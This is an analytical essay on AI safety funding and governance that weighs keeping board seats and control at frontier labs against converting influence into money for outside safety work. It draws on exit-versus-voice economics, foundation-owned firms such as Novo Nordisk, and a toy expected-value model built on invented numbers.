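Anthropic's gift of $40 million to Public First Action in 2026 is hard to classify as either inside influence or outside money. The group is bipartisan and Anthropic does not control it, which makes the gift outside money in form. Canelakes classes it as policy spending rather than charity. The gift is nearly five times METR's 2025 budget and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away that year.

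A lab can support a law for good reasons and still gain from it. Anthropic had evaluators working in its offices by October, so a rule requiring them at every lab would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. There is no public evidence that Anthropic tells Public First Action what to say. The group would learn how independent it is if it backed a policy that threatened Anthropic's plans, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and then asked for another $40 million.

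Other arrangements do more to limit conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to Britain's Alignment Project, but a government institute runs it, so neither company can quietly stop a project it dislikes. Coefficient Giving goes furthest. By default, it donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it gains nothing if the policies it funds raise the shares' value.

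The gift may be very effective at changing laws. Lawmakers regularly hear that safety rules would ruin the industry, and a frontier lab that pays to promote such rules is a good answer to that claim. A donor with no stake in AI who gave the same sum would be much less persuasive on that point. But the money exists only because Anthropic is a successful lab, and the company can stop paying when its interests change. The gift is better understood as an extension of the founders' inside influence than as a substitute for independent funding.

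### How much more the field could use

Evaluators and labs hire from the same small group of people. Barnes, who leads METR, has written that its recruiting is partly limited by its fundraising, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Coefficient now encourages its strongest groups to ask for higher salaries and more computing power. Some of the increase in giving will therefore go to paying the same researchers more. That isn't a waste if they would otherwise have joined a lab, but a tripled budget won't produce three times as much research.

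The gap in computing power is even larger. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic has committed to spend about 3,200 times that amount on computing power. Outside groups can still do good work on small models, or with access that a lab gives them, but they can't train a frontier model to see what goes wrong.

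There is decent evidence that the field could use more money than it had in 2025. METR said late that year that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work. That comes to about $15 million, nearly twice its budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools money from several donors, planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million.

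Small projects also lacked funding. A fund called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to distribute in summer 2026 and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it had enough money for only 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million, a trivial sum compared with the year's totals.

None of this proves that the extra money was well spent. Applicants ask for what they think they can get, and a fund with a new donor may lower its standards. Much of the 2026 money went to organisations too young to have results. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, will support a new alignment group called Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It could take several years to tell whether that was a better use of money than the seat on OpenAI's board, which cost less than a fifth as much.

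Funders can also have too few staff to make grants. Coefficient has about 75 staff for AI safety by Manifund's estimate, so each accounts for about $13 million in 2026. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint, and it has cut steps from its process in response. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. That speed is admirable, but it leaves little time to find out whether a plan is bad.

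Existing groups could most likely absorb perhaps twice the funding the field had in 2025, and spending more than that would require new organisations. If a tenth of the Anthropic employees' gifts and matching funds went to safety, that $6.6 billion would last about three and a half years at the rate of spending expected for 2026. Coefficient argues that money given now is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

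Coefficient also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient thinks that many of the best candidates now work at frontier AI companies and could do more good by leaving. Those who accept will give up their jobs inside a lab, and whatever influence came with them, for outside money.

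## Weighing control against money

A researcher who accepts an offer from Project Tailwind gives up a job inside a lab for money outside it. Founders, directors and shareholders have faced versions of this choice since 2014, with very different amounts of power and money at stake:

| Position | Formal power | Practical power | Decisions changed | Money obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI, 2017–21 | One vote on a board of up to eight | Weekly access to leaders and staff | None on the public record | None; it gave OpenAI $30 million |
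| DeepMind's founders inside Google, from 2014 | A reported contract with an ethics board and a ban on military use | Hassabis ran Google's main AI unit until August 2026 | Perhaps delayed military use | $400 million to $650 million for the lab |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Too little against 97% of the staff and Microsoft | Dismissed Altman, then took him back | None |
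| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2024–25 | Could refuse to sell control | Considerable, once two attorneys general intervened | Kept the right to appoint directors, dropped the profit caps | 26% of the company, about $130 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Appoints the company's directors; its committee can halt a release | Unknown; nine of eleven directors sit on both boards | None known | Has approved $1 billion in grants from its fortune |
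| OpenAI's safety staff | None | Their test results, and allies outside | Helped get GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | None as a group |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | Strong while staff and suppliers cooperate | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Pledges worth $112 billion, which they can revoke |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | Untested | None known | None |
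| Anthropic's early investors | Little or none | Little | None known | One couple moved its stake to a nonprofit |
| Outside evaluators, including government testers | None | Access that labs can withdraw | Got a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards fixed | Donations and public money; METR's 2025 budget was about $8.2 million |

Part-time directors and trustees had the widest legal powers but changed few decisions. The people who changed more either ran the company, as Anthropic's founders do, or brought management a test result it couldn't easily ignore. OpenAI's nonprofit board did best in 2025, when two public officials could block the deal it was considering.

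The comparison is a little unfair to boards, because a director's quiet successes are as hard to see as those of safety staff. But the cases are evidence against valuing a position by its legal powers alone.

### Exit and voice

Economists have studied a similar choice since Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children first, so the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. OpenAI lost many of its safety-minded staff in a similar way, first to Anthropic in 2021 and then in the resignations of 2024.

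The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, ask which strategy works better for shareholders who care about the harm a company does. (Hart also signed the 2025 open letter against selling the OpenAI nonprofit's control.) In their model, a firm causes harm *h* unless it pays a cost *d* to become clean. Society gains from the change if *h* is greater than *d*. Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to other people's welfare, and votes for the clean option if:

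λ × (*h* − *d*) > the shareholder's own share of *d*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can prevent $300 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, and that its shareholders give other people's welfare a thousandth of the weight they give their own. Each shareholder then values the $200 million net benefit to society at $200,000. Someone who owns 0.001% of the firm would lose only $1,000 and votes to prevent the harm, while someone who owns 10% would lose $10 million and votes against it. A majority of small, slightly altruistic shareholders therefore makes the choice that is best for society, while a large owner is too reluctant to prevent harm.

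Selling shares is much less effective. It lowers the price, which attracts selfish buyers, and their purchases offset much of the pressure on the firm. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), an earlier summary of their work, explains that if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of firms become clean. At the levels of altruism that experiments find, nobody in the model sells unless the harm is extreme. Selling works better than voting only when most investors are purely selfish, because they would outvote the others.

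Some evidence for this comes from real companies. *Exit or Voice?* (Saint-Jean, 2025) studied nearly 2,000 American mutual funds from 2013 to 2020, including funds that regularly voted for social proposals against management's wishes. When withdrawals by the funds' own investors forced them to sell 1% of a company's equity, the chance of a public controversy at that company over the next year rose by almost 30%. The threat of selling worked mainly where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price, and even there it had less effect than voting.

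These controversies were about issues such as discrimination and fraud, so they are weak evidence about whether shareholders could stop a training run. Saint-Jean also found that voting worked best when directors faced re-election, which matters less at a lab where ordinary shareholders can't choose the directors.

The sellers in these studies want to punish the company, whereas a safety-motivated actor who converts a position into money wants to spend it on safety. Jaan Tallinn could hardly slow Anthropic down by selling his shares, because someone else would buy them. His only good reason to sell would be that the money could achieve more elsewhere.

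### Where AI labs differ from the model

In the model, shareholders have a binding vote. But at Anthropic, public shareholders can't win an ordinary vote against united founders, and at OpenAI the foundation alone appoints the directors. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that voice is infeasible when one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook.

Like the reluctant 10% owner, the people with power at these labs often have a lot of money in a single company. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's fortune is OpenAI stock. Broccardo and colleagues' reasoning supports selling most of the shares and keeping the votes, because a holder with less to lose financially can vote more freely.

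Columbia law professor Gordon (2021) argues that small stakes don't protect investors when a whole industry has to change. Someone who owned a little of every AI company and chip supplier could lose heavily if they all slowed down. He also thinks that few shareholders are altruistic enough to accept large losses, and that shareholders disagree about which social goals matter most.

But Gordon also suggests a selfish motive for caution. Investors who own shares across the whole economy can't escape a risk that threatens all of it, so they may want companies to reduce that risk. He was writing mainly about climate change, but an AI catastrophe would threaten the same portfolios. Index funds could make this argument to any listed lab, though at Anthropic they would have to persuade the founders or the trust.

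The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is and that a firm can eliminate its share by becoming clean. Paul Christiano admits that few people share his view of AI's dangers. And a lab that holds back a dangerous model may find that a competitor releases something similar a few months later.

A clean company is also vulnerable to takeover. A selfish bidder can offer more than its market value, and each small shareholder accepts because one refusal would make no difference. The founders' votes protect Anthropic against such a bid, but not against an offer like Microsoft's in 2023, which could have taken most of OpenAI's staff without buying any shares.

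Exit by employees is more promising than exit by shareholders, because a leading researcher is much harder to replace than an investor. Broccardo and colleagues expect boycotts by highly qualified workers to work better than boycotts by consumers. They also think exit attracts more attention than voting, because each departure is news while a vote gets little coverage. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes stigma, endorsement and leading by example as a third kind of influence, besides exit and voice. Jan Leike's resignation brought public attention to OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers, but it didn't get his team the computing power it had asked for.

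### Companies that foundations own

Foundations own many large companies in northern Europe, and their history is the closest thing to a track record for an arrangement like OpenAI's. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, by Schroeder and Thomsen, covers foundations with at least 20% of a company's votes. The founder sets the foundation's purpose, which typically includes keeping the company alive and giving to charity, and a public authority supervises the foundation.

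Foundation-owned companies have done reasonably well. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) used accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than the others. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a wider review of research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable and socially responsive, but that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

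This is evidence that a foundation need not ruin its company. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation would make its company give up a profitable but dangerous product. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already doing well, which would make the average result look better.

A 2025 dispute at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a better test of control. The board wanted to add a few new directors and keep some continuity, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted a more extensive change. The company said its board called a special shareholders' meeting after considering the foundation's majority of the votes (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). The chair, the vice chair and five independent directors stepped down, and on 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the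 company's board (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

The Novo Nordisk Foundation could force a board overhaul without owning most of the company. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the foundation holds about a quarter of the shares but more than 70% of the votes.

OpenAI's nonprofit board lost a similar contest in 2023, but its task was harder. It tried to remove a popular chief executive, while the Danish foundation replaced part-time directors. Angry staff can also do more harm to a lab than to a drug company, because researchers can take much of what they know to a competitor, while patents and factories stay with the company. The Danish foundation also wanted to speed up the company's commercial strategy in the United States. A foundation that demanded slower growth for safety would probably meet more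 resistance from investors and employees.

Even Sørensen, whose side won, told investors that the way it happened was "not at all" the kind of governance the foundation wanted in future, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership*. Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She wants the company to know the foundation's "red lines" and the right advisers to be ready before a crisis.

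The OpenAI Foundation could easily copy this. If it told OpenAI's staff now which safety failures would make it halt a release or replace a director, they would have less reason to see either step as an unexplained attack on the company.

### Scarce seats and permanent sales

People who want to keep a position at a frontier lab often point out that the lab has only a handful of directors and controlling shareholders, while many people can supply money. They conclude that anyone with a seat should keep it and leave the funding to others. Seats have become harder to buy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy got one on OpenAI's board for $30 million. In 2025 Elon Musk offered more than 3,000 times as much for the nonprofit's assets, and its board refused. The comparison is rough because Musk wanted control of the company rather than a single vote.

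The premise that a scarce seat must be valuable is weak, because a director who loses every important vote also holds a scarce seat. Even a lone director gets early information and can influence colleagues before they vote, but this justifies only a modest price for such a seat, and a holder should probably accept a large offer for it.

A more persuasive argument is that control, once sold, usually can't be regained. Nobody knows yet which decisions will matter most, so there is value in waiting to sell.

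This assumes the influence will still exist next year. Holden Karnofsky's share of the votes shrank as OpenAI's board grew, and Google reorganised DeepMind until it was hard to say what its founders' agreement still covered. Some rights are much more durable, such as the Anthropic founders' majority on general matters, which new shares can't dilute.

How someone should use their influence depends on why people listen to them. Someone with a controlling vote can save it for an emergency. Influence that rests on a friendship with the chief executive may disappear after one argument and can rarely be sold, so its holder should use it early. Waiting to sell shares can also bring in more money. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for a small fraction of what they would have fetched in November 2026.

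### Who takes the seat next

If a safety-minded director leaves, someone else will probably take the seat. If that person cares less about safety, the departure makes the lab more dangerous, and the director's new work has to make up for it.

It is hard to know who the successor would be. Almost anyone in a powerful job can believe their replacement would be worse, and they have an interest in believing it. The record at OpenAI is mixed. Helen Toner, who followed Karnofsky onto the board, shared many of his concerns about AI. When she and Tasha McCauley lost their seats in 2023, the first new directors had less experience with AI safety, but Zico Kolter joined the board nine months later, and Christiano joined the foundation's board in 2026.

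Someone who still thinks the risk is too high can bargain before leaving. OpenAI's directors, for example, kept a seat for Adam D'Angelo and secured an investigation. A controlling shareholder can go further by giving the votes to an independent trust and selling the rest of the stake. The buyer's identity matters much less when the seller has too few votes to affect decisions. A company aligned with an Emirati sovereign wealth fund bought a large part of FTX's stake in Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that the sale changed how Anthropic treats safety.

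### What a position does to its holder

A commenter on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others. If everyone at a lab thinks they are changing their colleagues' minds more than their colleagues are changing theirs, some of them must be wrong.

Insiders may also make a lab look safer than it is. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, makes labs look more reputable by recommending jobs there. Some critics think that safety teams improve a lab's reputation more than its safety, and that this weakens public support for regulation. If so, even a researcher who does excellent work could make the world less safe.

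This argument supports leaving only if the damage outweighs what insiders achieve. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists advantages that few outside groups can match, such as large amounts of computing power and access to models well ahead of anything public. An outside group could hardly have found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before the launch unless OpenAI had given it access.

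In these cases, it is hard to tell corrupted judgement from an honest change of mind. Anthropic's leaders dropped their promise to pause, with no known pressure from investors. Hassabis came to defend military work that his agreement with Google had reportedly ruled out. Both gave reasons, some of them good. A new director could make later excuses harder by listing the decisions that would lead them to object publicly or resign, and giving the list to someone outside the company.

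Independent groups also face pressure, from donors and from friends at the labs. And people with a seat at a lab don't always stay silent, as Christiano's public warnings show.

### Whether there is time to use the money

If AI could become uncontrollable within three years, people who can act immediately have an advantage. A director can object at the next board meeting, while a new testing organisation has to hire staff first. On that timeline, someone who sells control could receive the money too late to spend it well.

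But donors can sometimes act faster than people with influence inside a lab. Anthropic's trust took well over a year to use its right to elect a majority, while Coefficient Giving approved one large grant in under two weeks. Donors with cash on hand can also support existing teams, such as METR and Apollo Research, instead of waiting for new ones.

Short timelines count most strongly against starting a complicated conversion now. OpenAI's restructuring took ten months from the published plan to the final agreement, even though the nonprofit kept much of its control. Short timelines are no reason to delay grants from money that is already available, and they make it less important that a director's influence may fade over ten years.

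### Pressure from both sides

Inside influence and outside money can make each other more effective. Outside campaigners and public officials helped OpenAI's nonprofit keep its right to appoint directors. At Anthropic, METR's evaluators could start work because Dario Amodei had the power to let them in.

However, the two sides compete for the same people, including Christiano. If Project Tailwind recruits many of the best safety researchers from one lab, the new organisations may have fewer allies there to act on their findings.

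Someone who accepts that both kinds of work matter still has to choose which to add to. A lab's only safety-minded director probably has a better reason to stay than one of five such directors. Likewise, an extra billion dollars is worth more to a field with little funding than to one struggling to spend what it has.

### An estimate with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Every input is invented. Call a moment decisive if a lab's choice substantially changes the risk of an AI disaster. The value of a seat is then:

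chance of a decisive moment × added chance of prevailing × risk removed

The added chance of prevailing is the holder's chance minus the chance of whoever would otherwise have the seat. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of a decisive moment, the holder adds 0.1 to the chance that the safer choice wins, and that choice removes 2 percentage points of risk. Holding the seat then reduces expected risk by 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.06 percentage points.

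Suppose also that spending *M* billion dollars on outside safety work removes 0.1 × ln(1 + *M*) percentage points of risk. The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, because donors fund the best projects first, so each extra billion removes less risk than the one before. The first billion removes about 0.07 points and the fifth adds less than 0.02. In total, $5 billion removes about 0.18 points, three times as much as the seat.

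The seat wins once the holder's added chance of prevailing exceeds about 0.3. The other inputs can also reverse the result:

| Input | Invented value | Value at which the seat and the money are equal | What the cases can tell us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive moment | 0.3 | 0.9 | Little; no dispute so far is known to have been decisive |
| Added chance of prevailing | 0.1 | 0.3 | The most, though many disputes stay private |
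| Risk removed by the safer choice | 2 points | 6 points | Almost nothing |
| Effect of outside money | 0.1 | 0.03 | Some decisions changed, but nobody has measured the risk removed |
| Money for safety work | $5 billion | $0.8 billion | Prices and pledges, but rarely the share for safety |

Each figure in the third column applies only if the other inputs stay the same. The seat is worth more than the money on offer only if a decisive moment is very likely or the person in the seat would make a large difference.

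The added chance of prevailing depends on the holder's willingness to use their power as well as the power itself. Suppose Anthropic's founders had a 90% chance of making a cautious decision stick but only a 50% chance of wanting to make it. They would then act cautiously 45% of the time. If their replacements would do so 15% of the time, the founders would add 0.3, just enough to match the $5 billion. If the chance that they wanted to make the decision fell to 30%, they would add only 0.12. The cases therefore raise more doubt about what the founders would choose than about whether they could enforce it, whereas the doubt about OpenAI's board in 2023 was whether it could enforce its decision.

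*M* includes only money that goes to safety. OpenAI's December 2024 plan for its nonprofit did not list AI safety among the nonprofit's causes, so a sale on those terms might have reduced AI risk very little, even at a high price.

The value of another donation also depends on what other donors give. If they had already provided $5.1 billion, another $5 billion would remove only about 0.06 points, the same as the seat. Anthropic's employees and the company's matching fund could provide the $5.1 billion by giving a tenth of their promised donations to AI safety. Growth in outside funding therefore strengthens the case for keeping control, because money is becoming less scarce while seats are not.

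Short timelines have a similar effect. If donors could usefully spend only $1 billion before the decisive moment, the money would remove about 0.07 points, and to match that the seat would need to add only 0.12 to the chance of prevailing. But influence can also fade. If it shrank by 20% a year and the decisive moment was equally likely to come in any of the next five years, the seat's expected value would fall from 0.06 to 0.04 points.

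Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant looks better in this calculation than its critics might expect. Spending $30 million on other safety work would have removed only 0.003 points. With a 0.3 chance of a decisive moment, the seat would have been worth more than that spending if Karnofsky added half a percentage point to the chance of prevailing. But he left after about four and a half years, long before the models that now worry Christiano. If the chance of a decisive moment in that period was only 1%, he would have needed to add 15 percentage points, which is a lot for one director among as many as eight.

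The estimate also leaves out the harm a seat can do. If a respected director attracted enough investors and researchers to increase the risk by 0.06 points, the hypothetical seat would have no net benefit. The estimate for outside money leaves out a similar harm, since some safety research also makes AI more capable.

Some shareholders don't have to choose between control and money. If a shareholder could raise $5 billion by selling shares without losing control, the seat and the money together would remove about 0.24 points, more than either alone. Anthropic's founders will soon be in this position, and the OpenAI Foundation comes close to it.
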